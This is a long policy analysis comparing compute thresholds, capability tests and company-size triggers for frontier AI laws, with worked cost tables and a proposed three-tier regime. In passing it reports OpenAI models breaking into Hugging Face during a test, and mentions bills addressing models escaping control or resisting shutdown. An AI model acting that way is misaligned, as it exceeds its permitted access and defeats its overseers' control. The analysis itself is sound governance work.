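40 + 19 − 4 = 55 harmless models

The fractions are averages over many such groups of models. The last two columns below use the earlier assumption that missing a dangerous model does as much harm as 10 needless designations under a safeguard trigger and 100 under a scope trigger. The totals leave out the cost of the tests.

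| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Tests needed | Total cost as a safeguard trigger | Total cost as a scope trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 9 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 140 |
| Test alone | 8 | 19 | 200 | 39 | 219 |
| Both required | 7.2 | 4 | 49 | 32 | 284 |
| Either is enough | 9.8 | 55 | 151 | 57 | 75 |

For deciding what the law covers, accepting either test costs the least and requiring both costs by far the most. The order reverses for triggering safeguards, where requiring both costs the least and accepting either costs the most. A legislature that accepted these costs would therefore apply the law when either test is met, but impose its heaviest duties only when both are.

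The sequential design combines compute and capability in tiers. Compute alone determines which models the law covers, while the requirement for safeguards in effect depends on both compute and capability. In the example, 7.2 dangerous models get safeguards, 1.8 have only the basic duties, and 1 isn't covered by the law. Among the harmless models, 4 get safeguards they don't need and 36 have only the basic duties.

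Covering models that meet either measure would bring in most of the dangerous models below the compute threshold, but testers would have to examine all 151 models there. If each test counts as a tenth of a needless designation, testing raises the total from 75 to 90.1, still well below the 140 for compute alone. Getting access to models whose developers the law doesn't yet cover is still the harder problem.

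### When both measures miss the same model

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. Suppose a small company makes a distilled model by training it on a much larger model's virology answers. If the law counts only the compute used in the small model's own training, the model falls far below the threshold. Because small models copy large ones only in part, it may also score too low on a cheap general benchmark to be given the more thorough biology test. Testers might also put less effort into a small model from a little-known company. The model's small size then makes both measures more likely to miss it, even if it has kept the dangerous skill.

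If the one dangerous model below the compute threshold is like this, accepting either measure catches 9 dangerous models instead of 9.8. That is no more than compute alone catches, and the regulator flags 15 more harmless models. Requiring both measures catches 8 instead of 7.2, because both now miss the same model.

The errors could also offset each other. If the test reliably caught distilled models, a rule covering models that meet either measure would catch all 10 dangerous models, while a rule requiring both would catch only 7. Before relying on a combination, regulators could give the danger test to a set of distilled models and their teachers to see how often the test misses a skill that a small model has kept.

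Requiring both measures also screens out fewer harmless models when the two measures flag the same ones. This can happen because large models with broad knowledge tend to do well on written tests, whether or not they could help anyone cause harm. If all 19 harmless models that the test flags are also above the compute threshold, requiring both measures flags all 19 instead of 4.

### Using test results to move the compute threshold

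Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested adjusting the compute threshold with broad evaluations, and a regulator could do the same with tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose testers find five models with a dangerous ability in one year, and the one with the least training compute used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for the ability falls by two-thirds each year, it will take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. A threshold meant to last the year should be no higher than that. Developers would still only have to count operations, and they would know the threshold before they started training.

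Test results could also justify a higher threshold. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if a better understanding of the models above it showed that those models posed limited risk. Heim and Koessler would also consider how many people are able and willing to misuse AI, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures.

However, regulators who test only the models above the threshold will miss any dangerous model below it. In the example, one of the 151 models below the threshold is dangerous. A random sample of 30 has about a 20 percent chance of including it, so a test with 80 percent sensitivity has about a 16 percent chance of finding it. Regulators would do better to pick models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, the check that Erben and colleagues proposed.

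Even if a search finds a dangerous model, the result might not help set the compute threshold. If the model took only 10^23 FLOP to train, a threshold low enough to include it would also include many ordinary language models. A power to designate individual models handles such exceptions better.

### How the EU combines them

The *EU AI Act* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The legal test is therefore capability, but exceeding the compute threshold shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

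*Article 52*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out a two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which applies to any model that meets the high-impact test, not only to models above 10^25 FLOP. The page's summary, which isn't legally binding, says that providers must notify when a model meets either the compute threshold or the high-impact test. But without an official benchmark, a provider below the threshold has no clear way to know whether its model matches the most advanced ones.

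When it notifies the Commission, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's "specific characteristics" mean it "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.

Suppose a company trains a new model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and the model scores 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the best model scores 167. That score is good evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. But Article 52 is about systemic risk, and a model far behind the leaders might still help with a cyberattack. The company could reply that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them doesn't pose systemic risk. The company would be safer submitting results from danger tests as well.

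Rebuttal gives capability tests a legal role, but it depends on low scores, which are weaker evidence than high ones. The company also has a motive to get a low score. The Commission would therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The new panel has 60 experts, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The Act's explanatory text also lets the Commission designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 113*).

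The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy used in training, benchmark results, and the number of users, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces a passage that also lists the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools. For models behind AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", though it calls its views on agents preliminary. The Commission could therefore consider what a model can do with tools, which a count of training operations or a test of the model without them would not show.

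This flexibility makes designation hard to predict. The passages above list factors to weigh but don't specify how much each one counts. The Commission's guidelines offer indicative criteria but no exhaustive list or methodology, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. A small developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP can therefore only guess whether the Commission will designate it.

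A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission designated, so a provider whose model qualified through the compute presumption doesn't have it, even if newer models have since far surpassed that model.

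The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq reports that one set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

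It is unclear whether anyone has used the two exceptions to the compute threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but there seems to be no confirmed public record of a successful rebuttal or of a designation below 10^25 FLOP. EU law therefore sets out in detail how to combine compute and capability, but there is little evidence so far of how well this works.

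### The case for company size

Dean Ball, whose essays criticized compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules would apply based on a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally. A rule about single models can miss that conduct, and it has to keep up with changes in how developers build them.

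Size is also a practical test because a company knows its spending and revenue before it trains the next model, and accountants can check both. Once the company is covered, its duties can extend to models it never releases. For example, OpenAI would have been covered as a company in July 2026, even though the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The law's definition of an incident would still determine whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

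In practice, lawmakers and companies have mostly combined size with compute:

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duties of large developers | More than 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing that would cost more than $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year |

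Each row requires both tests, but SB 53 uses size only to decide who has the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. It still covers smaller developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would use both tests to decide whether a developer is covered. Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

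The company's earlier proposal set different financial limits: about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The new revenue limit is five times as high and counts only revenue from AI. The new limits exempt more young companies and large firms that earn little from AI and spend little on developing it.

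Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft bill, based on the framework, that Anthropic later gave members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it was likely to soon cause harm on about the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, which is over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Company size and compute would thus determine who is covered, but blocking a model would require a judgment about its risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, since the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline in June without it.

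The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

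The amount of compute allowed under a dollar limit rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. At the earlier estimate of $35 million for a 10^26 run in 2026, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. If prices halve every two years, it will buy about 5.7 × 10^26 by 2028. The bill uses cloud prices, which are higher than the rental rates behind that estimate, so a developer would reach its limit with fewer operations.

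The revenue test could apply too late because it is based on revenue from the system itself in the previous calendar year. Under a literal reading, a company that releases a system in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it that year would not be covered for that system until January 2028, by which time it may have released a successor. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

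The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a structured test and used an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside such tests. A threshold based on company size covers internal models only if the law's other definitions include them.

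### The objection from small developers

The expert report that Governor Newsom requested is skeptical of thresholds based on company size. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- costs, including training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its results on a test;
- impact, such as its number of users.

They consider generic developer thresholds undesirable because small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. Their main example is DeepSeek, but they add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also fairly small by measures such as head count. A size threshold could also apply to a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

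They don't endorse compute alone either, because it varies greatly between kinds of model, such as text and image models, and doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. They say it may work best as an initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. They find thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact more promising but not yet practical, because it is unclear which evaluations are trustworthy, and developers of open models may not know how people use their models.

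They consider how well a threshold fits the law's purpose, when a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 sets nearly the same criteria for California's yearly review.

Defenders of size tests have a good answer to part of this. The report warns about customary business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, but AI revenue and AI research spending are more specific. They would leave out a carmaker with a small AI team and still easily cover Anthropic and OpenAI, despite their modest head counts. Adding a compute test would also exclude companies that only use other people's models.

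DeepSeek is a harder case because it exposes a problem with compute thresholds as well as size tests. By the company's figures, the base model for R1 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The later training stages, at roughly a fifth of the total, bring it to about 4 × 10^24. That is below both compute thresholds in the table, so R1 would have fallen outside SB 53 and Anthropic's framework regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. Only a capability test or a power of designation could have covered the model.

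Another reply is that small companies can't afford the same duties as large ones. Bommasani and colleagues accept that exempting small businesses makes sense if the purpose is to encourage startups, but they suggest classifying developers by their models' test results if the purpose is to prevent misuse. A developer's low revenue is little reason to exempt a dangerous model from a law about catastrophic harm.

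Suppose that, in the example of 200 models, small companies made 1 of the 9 dangerous models above the compute threshold and 20 of the 40 harmless ones. Exempting small companies would avoid 20 needless designations but miss one more dangerous model. If that miss does as much harm as 100 needless designations, the exemption does more harm than it prevents. Company size is therefore better suited to deciding how much paperwork a developer has to do, and who pays for the tests, than to deciding whether anyone examines a dangerous model.

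Heim and Koessler suggest another use of size, measured by a model's number of users. Combining this number with compute would help identify the most widely used models, and combining compute with capability evaluations the most capable ones. The number of users isn't known before release, so regulators could use it to add duties later but not as a first filter.

### An illustrative three-tier regime

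The following illustrative regime combines parts of these laws and proposals, but nobody has proposed it in this form. Placing a model in Tier 1 is easy, while placing it in a tier with heavier duties requires stronger evidence.

| | Tier 1: notice | Tier 2: full assessment | Tier 3: controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Models above 10^25 FLOP; models below it that the regulator designates | Models for which a short screening test can't rule out a dangerous ability | Models that show a dangerous ability in the full assessment |
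| Evidence | The developer's count of operations, checked against bills for computing; for designation, unusually high scores for the compute used, distillation from a much larger model, or training largely on biological data | Screening results and their margin of error | Results from an independent team using realistic tools and a large budget |
| Duties | Notify the regulator, protect the parameters, take the screening test, report incidents, including those in internal tests | Independent evaluation, published results, temporary safeguards | Lasting safeguards against the ability found, stronger security, no public release of the parameters |
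| How a model leaves | The developer shows that it is no more capable or risky than a reference model already cleared | Two teams fail to find the ability, and more effort no longer improves the results | New evidence that the ability is gone or no longer dangerous, at the earliest six months after entry |

Company size would not affect which tier a model enters. In Tier 2, developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending would pay for the independent evaluation and publish a risk report every six months. The regulator would pay for smaller developers' evaluations and require shorter reports from them. Anthropic's framework also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

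Developers would notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main training run, the point Erben and colleagues propose. In Tier 3, the regulator could ask a court to stop a release if the safeguards were inadequate, as in Anthropic's draft bill. The six-month wait before a developer can ask for a review comes from Article 52, but here every Tier 3 developer could ask for one, regardless of how its model first entered the regime.

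To see how many models each tier might hold, suppose the regulator designates 15 of the 151 models below the compute threshold, including the only dangerous one. The screening test sends 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones to the full assessment. The full assessment is as accurate as the test in the earlier example, and its errors are independent of the screening errors.

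| Models that reach | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 10 | 54 |
| Tier 2 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| Tier 3 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

About 26 models need a full assessment, compared with 200 if testers examined every model. At the earlier staffing estimate, that would take about 47 people for a year instead of 364. The regime puts controls on 7.6 dangerous models and 1.6 harmless ones, compared with 7.2 and 4 in the earlier example that required both measures.

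Much of this depends on the regulator finding the dangerous model below the compute threshold. The distilled virology model may have unremarkable public benchmark scores, so the developer or someone else would have to report the distillation. If the regulator overlooks the model, it stays outside all three tiers.

The rule for leaving a tier is the other weak point. On average, the full assessment misses 1.9 of the 9.5 dangerous models in Tier 2, and those would leave if one low score were enough. Requiring a low score on a second test, with the same sensitivity and independent errors, would cut that number to about 0.4. But a second team using the same prompts and tools as the first would tend to miss the same models, so it should choose its own methods and see the first team's results only after finishing its own test.

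## How would a law move from one trigger to the other?

Legislators who start with a compute threshold and hope to switch to capability tests later must decide who can make the switch. They can keep the decision for themselves, give it to an agency, or let an agency propose changes for them to approve. Their choice affects how quickly the law can adapt as the technology changes and how well developers can predict their duties.

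### Who can change the trigger

The simplest arrangement is a number in the statute that only the legislature can change. New York's legislature revised its definition in March 2026, before the RAISE Act took effect. Besides the provision on distilled models, it removed a $100 million minimum for the cost of training compute, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. Legislatures are often slower, and a developer who thinks the number is wrong can only lobby for an amendment or challenge the law in court.

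California adds the Department of Technology's yearly review. The department could recommend a capability test, but the definition changes only if the legislature acts.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it amend the figure and add benchmarks by delegated act in response to developments such as more efficient algorithms and hardware. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. A developer could contest the presumption for its own model or challenge the new figure in the EU courts, though the courts have strict rules on who may sue.

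The Commission could use this power to phase in a capability trigger. It could first adopt a benchmark score, such as the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, as a second way for a model to enter the systemic-risk category. If the score worked well, the Commission could raise the compute figure until few models entered the category on compute alone. The Commission may not be able to remove compute altogether, because Article 51(3) only lets it amend the threshold. As of October 2026, it hadn't taken even the smaller step of raising the figure to 10^26, which Erben and colleagues recommended.

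The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation, after public comment, but couldn't lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision, and give developers at least 180 days' notice of a change.

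This power doesn't fit the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must set the threshold to cover models that pose catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. In the example of 200 models, raising the threshold could exempt some of the 40 harmless models above it but couldn't cover the dangerous one below it. Only Congress could lower the threshold to cover that model, or replace the count of operations with a test.

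The schedule could also leave the threshold far behind. If the Under Secretary waits the full two years and then gives 180 days' notice, about two and a half years pass. With the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, they would grow by a factor of:

4^2.5 = 32

A threshold that started at one-tenth of the largest run would by then be at 1/320 of it.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The new definition could be based on capability, so the bill offers a possible route from one trigger to the other,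 though any political fight over the definition would delay the change.

The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would delegate much more, letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write and update the definition itself. This could be the fastest route in the United States, but its value to developers would depend on how much notice Congress required and whether it allowed appeals.

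CAISI's legal position is also weak. Congress had not formally authorized it as of June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, and it was recently renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If Congress wants CAISI to define who a law covers, it should first establish the center by statute, so that an administration can't eliminate the definition by reorganizing the center.

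| Route | Who decides | Speed | A developer's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute | Legislature | No timetable | Lobby, or challenge the law in court |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | No deadline for the legislature | Same |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after adoption | Contest the presumption for its own model; limited access to the EU courts |
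| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Under Secretary, upward only | Review at least every two years, then at least 180 days' notice | Comment on the proposed rule, then normally sue |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal | No timetable for approval | Lobby Congress before it votes |
| Center for Data Innovation's proposal | CAISI | Regular updates | Depends on the statute |

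### The federal bills of late 2026

As of early December, three bills, either before Congress or in draft, would create federal oversight of advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test or verify | Federal control | Status in early December 2026 |
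|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards | Original in two House committees; Representative Lori Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards; the commerce secretary could block a release | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A developer would need approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |

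The date for the MONITOR Act comes from Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, and the committee referrals come from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's July policy framework also includes a proposal called the SAFE AI Act, which is separate from this draft.

Like the state laws, the original FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations and assigns heavier duties by company size. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, including its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and hire an auditor every year. Licensed verifiers would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

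The bill's sponsors had considered a narrower scope in their June draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft defined frontier developers by revenue as well as compute.

Hashim and colleagues compare what the three bills would let the government do, but don't give the scope triggers of SAFE or MONITOR. Under both bills, a model could fail a government standard or be refused approval after an evaluation. Evaluations used this way are safeguard triggers, so each statute would still need a separate rule for which models to evaluate.

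The SAFE draft would rely on capability measurements more than the others. CAISI could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits, which it could enforce only by measuring them repeatedly. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows in that time by a factor of:

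2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 23

A test that was difficult when Congress passed the bill could be too easy to be useful when the duties began.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, also uses a capability definition to decide which AI to ban. It defines superintelligence by abilities such as accelerating AI research, entering secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the second ability were enough on its own, the definition would already cover the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. A ban needs a far more exact cutoff than a testing requirement, because a false positive would keep a useful product off the market.

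None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author on the FRONTIER Act, hadn't signed on to her changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January.

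Trahan's revision would also let stronger state laws stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress later adopted a capability trigger and again left stronger state laws in force, the states could keep their compute thresholds. Developers would then have to follow both the federal and state rules until each state changed its law.

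### Who should build the tests

An agency with the power to adopt a capability trigger also needs tests to base it on. The clearest public example of federal work on such tests is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and that the answers could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

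Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error around that top score is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.038

A cutoff at 60 percent would clearly cover the best models, but one at 65 percent would fall within the margin of error. Adding questions would narrow that margin but wouldn't show whether a correct answer helps a novice make anything. Written tests in biology have the same weakness.

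Models usually answered even the questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. That result is useful for judging safeguards, but it is of little use for deciding which models a law should cover. Regulators need the accuracy score for that decision.

Scale and CAISI kept the questions secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says governments need their own tests because models become fitted to tests that are widely distributed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is taking a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026) says in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

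Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025 and took more than a year to publish one benchmark in one field, which is a small base for a statute. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors without human help, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The tracking would produce public measurements in an area where existing tests are close to their limits.

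People who want more testing disagree about who should do it. Fenkell prefers that companies like his build tests in fields the government chooses, while the government interprets the results and makes the decisions. His company, Scale, would profit from that arrangement and also works for the private sector.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification, argues for competing licensed verifiers. It says a statute that fixes a single testing method will fall behind the technology. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified were less safe than required.

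The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more open to government testing. It argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private testing industry built from scratch.

Competition between verifiers makes more sense for testing safeguards than for deciding whether a law applies. Two verifiers may reasonably use different methods to find weaknesses in a developer's protections. But if they disagree about whether the law applies, a developer will hire the one with the more favorable test. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason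 to be lenient. A single government test would be a fairer way to decide whether the law applies, even if a contractor wrote the questions.

The Institute also examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release it if CAISI misses a deadline. The requirement would work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. A law that used capability tests to decide which models it covers would have the same problem if it treated untested models as exempt. If the law instead covered models above a compute threshold until CAISI finished testing them, developers wouldn't benefit from delays.

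### Running both triggers at once

A cautious legislature could run the two triggers side by side for several years, giving legal force only to the compute threshold. Regulators would record what the capability test would have decided for each model and then investigate the differences. Applied to the invented group of 200 models, with the same independent errors as before, this gives:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
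|---|---|---|
| Both triggers flag the model | 7.2 | 4 |
| Only compute flags it | 1.8 | 36 |
| Only the test flags it | 0.8 | 15 |
| Neither flags it | 0.2 | 135 |

The regulator can learn which trigger is better only from the roughly 54 models on which the two disagree. These include 36 harmless models that only the compute threshold flags and 15 that only the test flags, so one round would probably be enough to show that the test causes fewer needless designations.

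Evidence about missed dangers would take much longer to collect, because the triggers disagree on only 2.6 dangerous models. A regulator would need to examine nearly 400 models to expect five such cases. Even then, if the triggers were equally good, the chance that all five would favor compute is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. A more even split would be weak evidence that either trigger was better. The regulator would also need an independent way to establish that those models were dangerous.

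A trial would also tend to make the test look more reliable than it is. Developers have little reason to hide a model's abilities while the result has no legal effect, so the regulator might see few attempts at manipulation until after the switch. And the trial must include models below the compute threshold, whose developers aren't required to give the regulator access. Regulators could start with open-weight models, which anyone can test.

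### Changing one danger at a time

A law could also replace the compute threshold with capability tests for one danger at a time. Cybersecurity is the natural first choice because its tests are the most reliable and the threshold under Executive Order 14409 already concerns only cyber capabilities. The compute threshold would remain for biology until researchers had better laboratory evidence.

Suppose one company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is poor at hacking, and another uses 10^25 to distill a model that is skilled at it. Once the law switched from a compute threshold to a capability test for cybersecurity, the first model would no longer need cyber safeguards, but its developer would still have to assess it for biological risk. The second model would be subject only to the cyber rules. Congress could list the dangers in the statute and let an agency switch each one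 to a capability test by regulation once that test met published standards.

General duties, such as incident reporting and protecting a model's parameters, are harder to fit into this scheme. They apply to every danger, including ones nobody has identified, so they should stay tied to compute until the end of the transition. Keeping track of several triggers would also burden developers, but it is easier to plan for than a single date on which the whole definition changes.

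### Letting the compute threshold expire

A legislature that wanted to be sure of a change could set an end date for the compute threshold. The date would pressure the agency to finish its tests, but if they weren't ready by then, no model would be covered. A safer statute would end the threshold only after the agency showed that its tests met stated conditions, such as validity and repeatability.

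Such conditions give the agency a conflict of interest, because it would be certifying its own work. It might also never certify the test if keeping the compute threshold were easier. The law could have an outside body report on the test every year and require the agency to explain publicly why it had or hadn't switched.

The compute threshold should also return automatically if the test stops working. Suppose an agency proposes a rule based on a test that is reliable for tasks of up to 16 hours, when the best model can complete 4-hour tasks. Rulemaking takes six months, and developers then get six months' notice. If task length doubles every four months, the best model can complete 32-hour tasks by the time the rule takes effect. The test could still identify models above a low cutoff, but not distinguish among the most capable ones. The rule would need a procedure for adopting new versions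 of the test without repeating the rulemaking.

Developers could reasonably ask that the law apply the scope rule in force when they start the main training run. This would protect them from a rule change during training, but it would leave some models under an outdated rule for months. The regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its power to designate individual models.

### Influence and secrecy

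The largest developers would strongly influence any of these procedures, because they have the newest models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Their own models would probably exceed any sensible capability cutoff, so they have less to gain from arguing over whether the law covers them than from weak safeguards, or from tests that they already run and smaller rivals can't afford.

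The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold but not lower it. If companies near the threshold persuade the Under Secretary to raise it, a later Under Secretary who thinks this was a mistake can't reverse it. A power to move the threshold in either direction, with published reasons, would be safer.

Companies can also support useful rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than its competitors had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would make consulting the private sector part of writing the definition. A statute that did this should also give outside researchers and small developers a formal role, and require the agency to publish the advice it receives.

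Secret questions protect a test from cheating, but they make a result hard to dispute. The regulator could publish the cutoff, the harness, the budget and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions secret. It could release old questions once it had replaced them, so outsiders could look for faults. Releasing a quarter of a 600-question test each year, for example, would mean writing and checking 150 replacements.

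A developer also needs a way to appeal. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a fast administrative hearing for emergency orders against a model, in which the commerce secretary has to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and to the appeals court above it. Congress could provide the same route for disputed test results and let the judge see the secret test questions in private. The developer's duties could stay in force during the appeal, so that it couldn't use an appeal to release an untested model.
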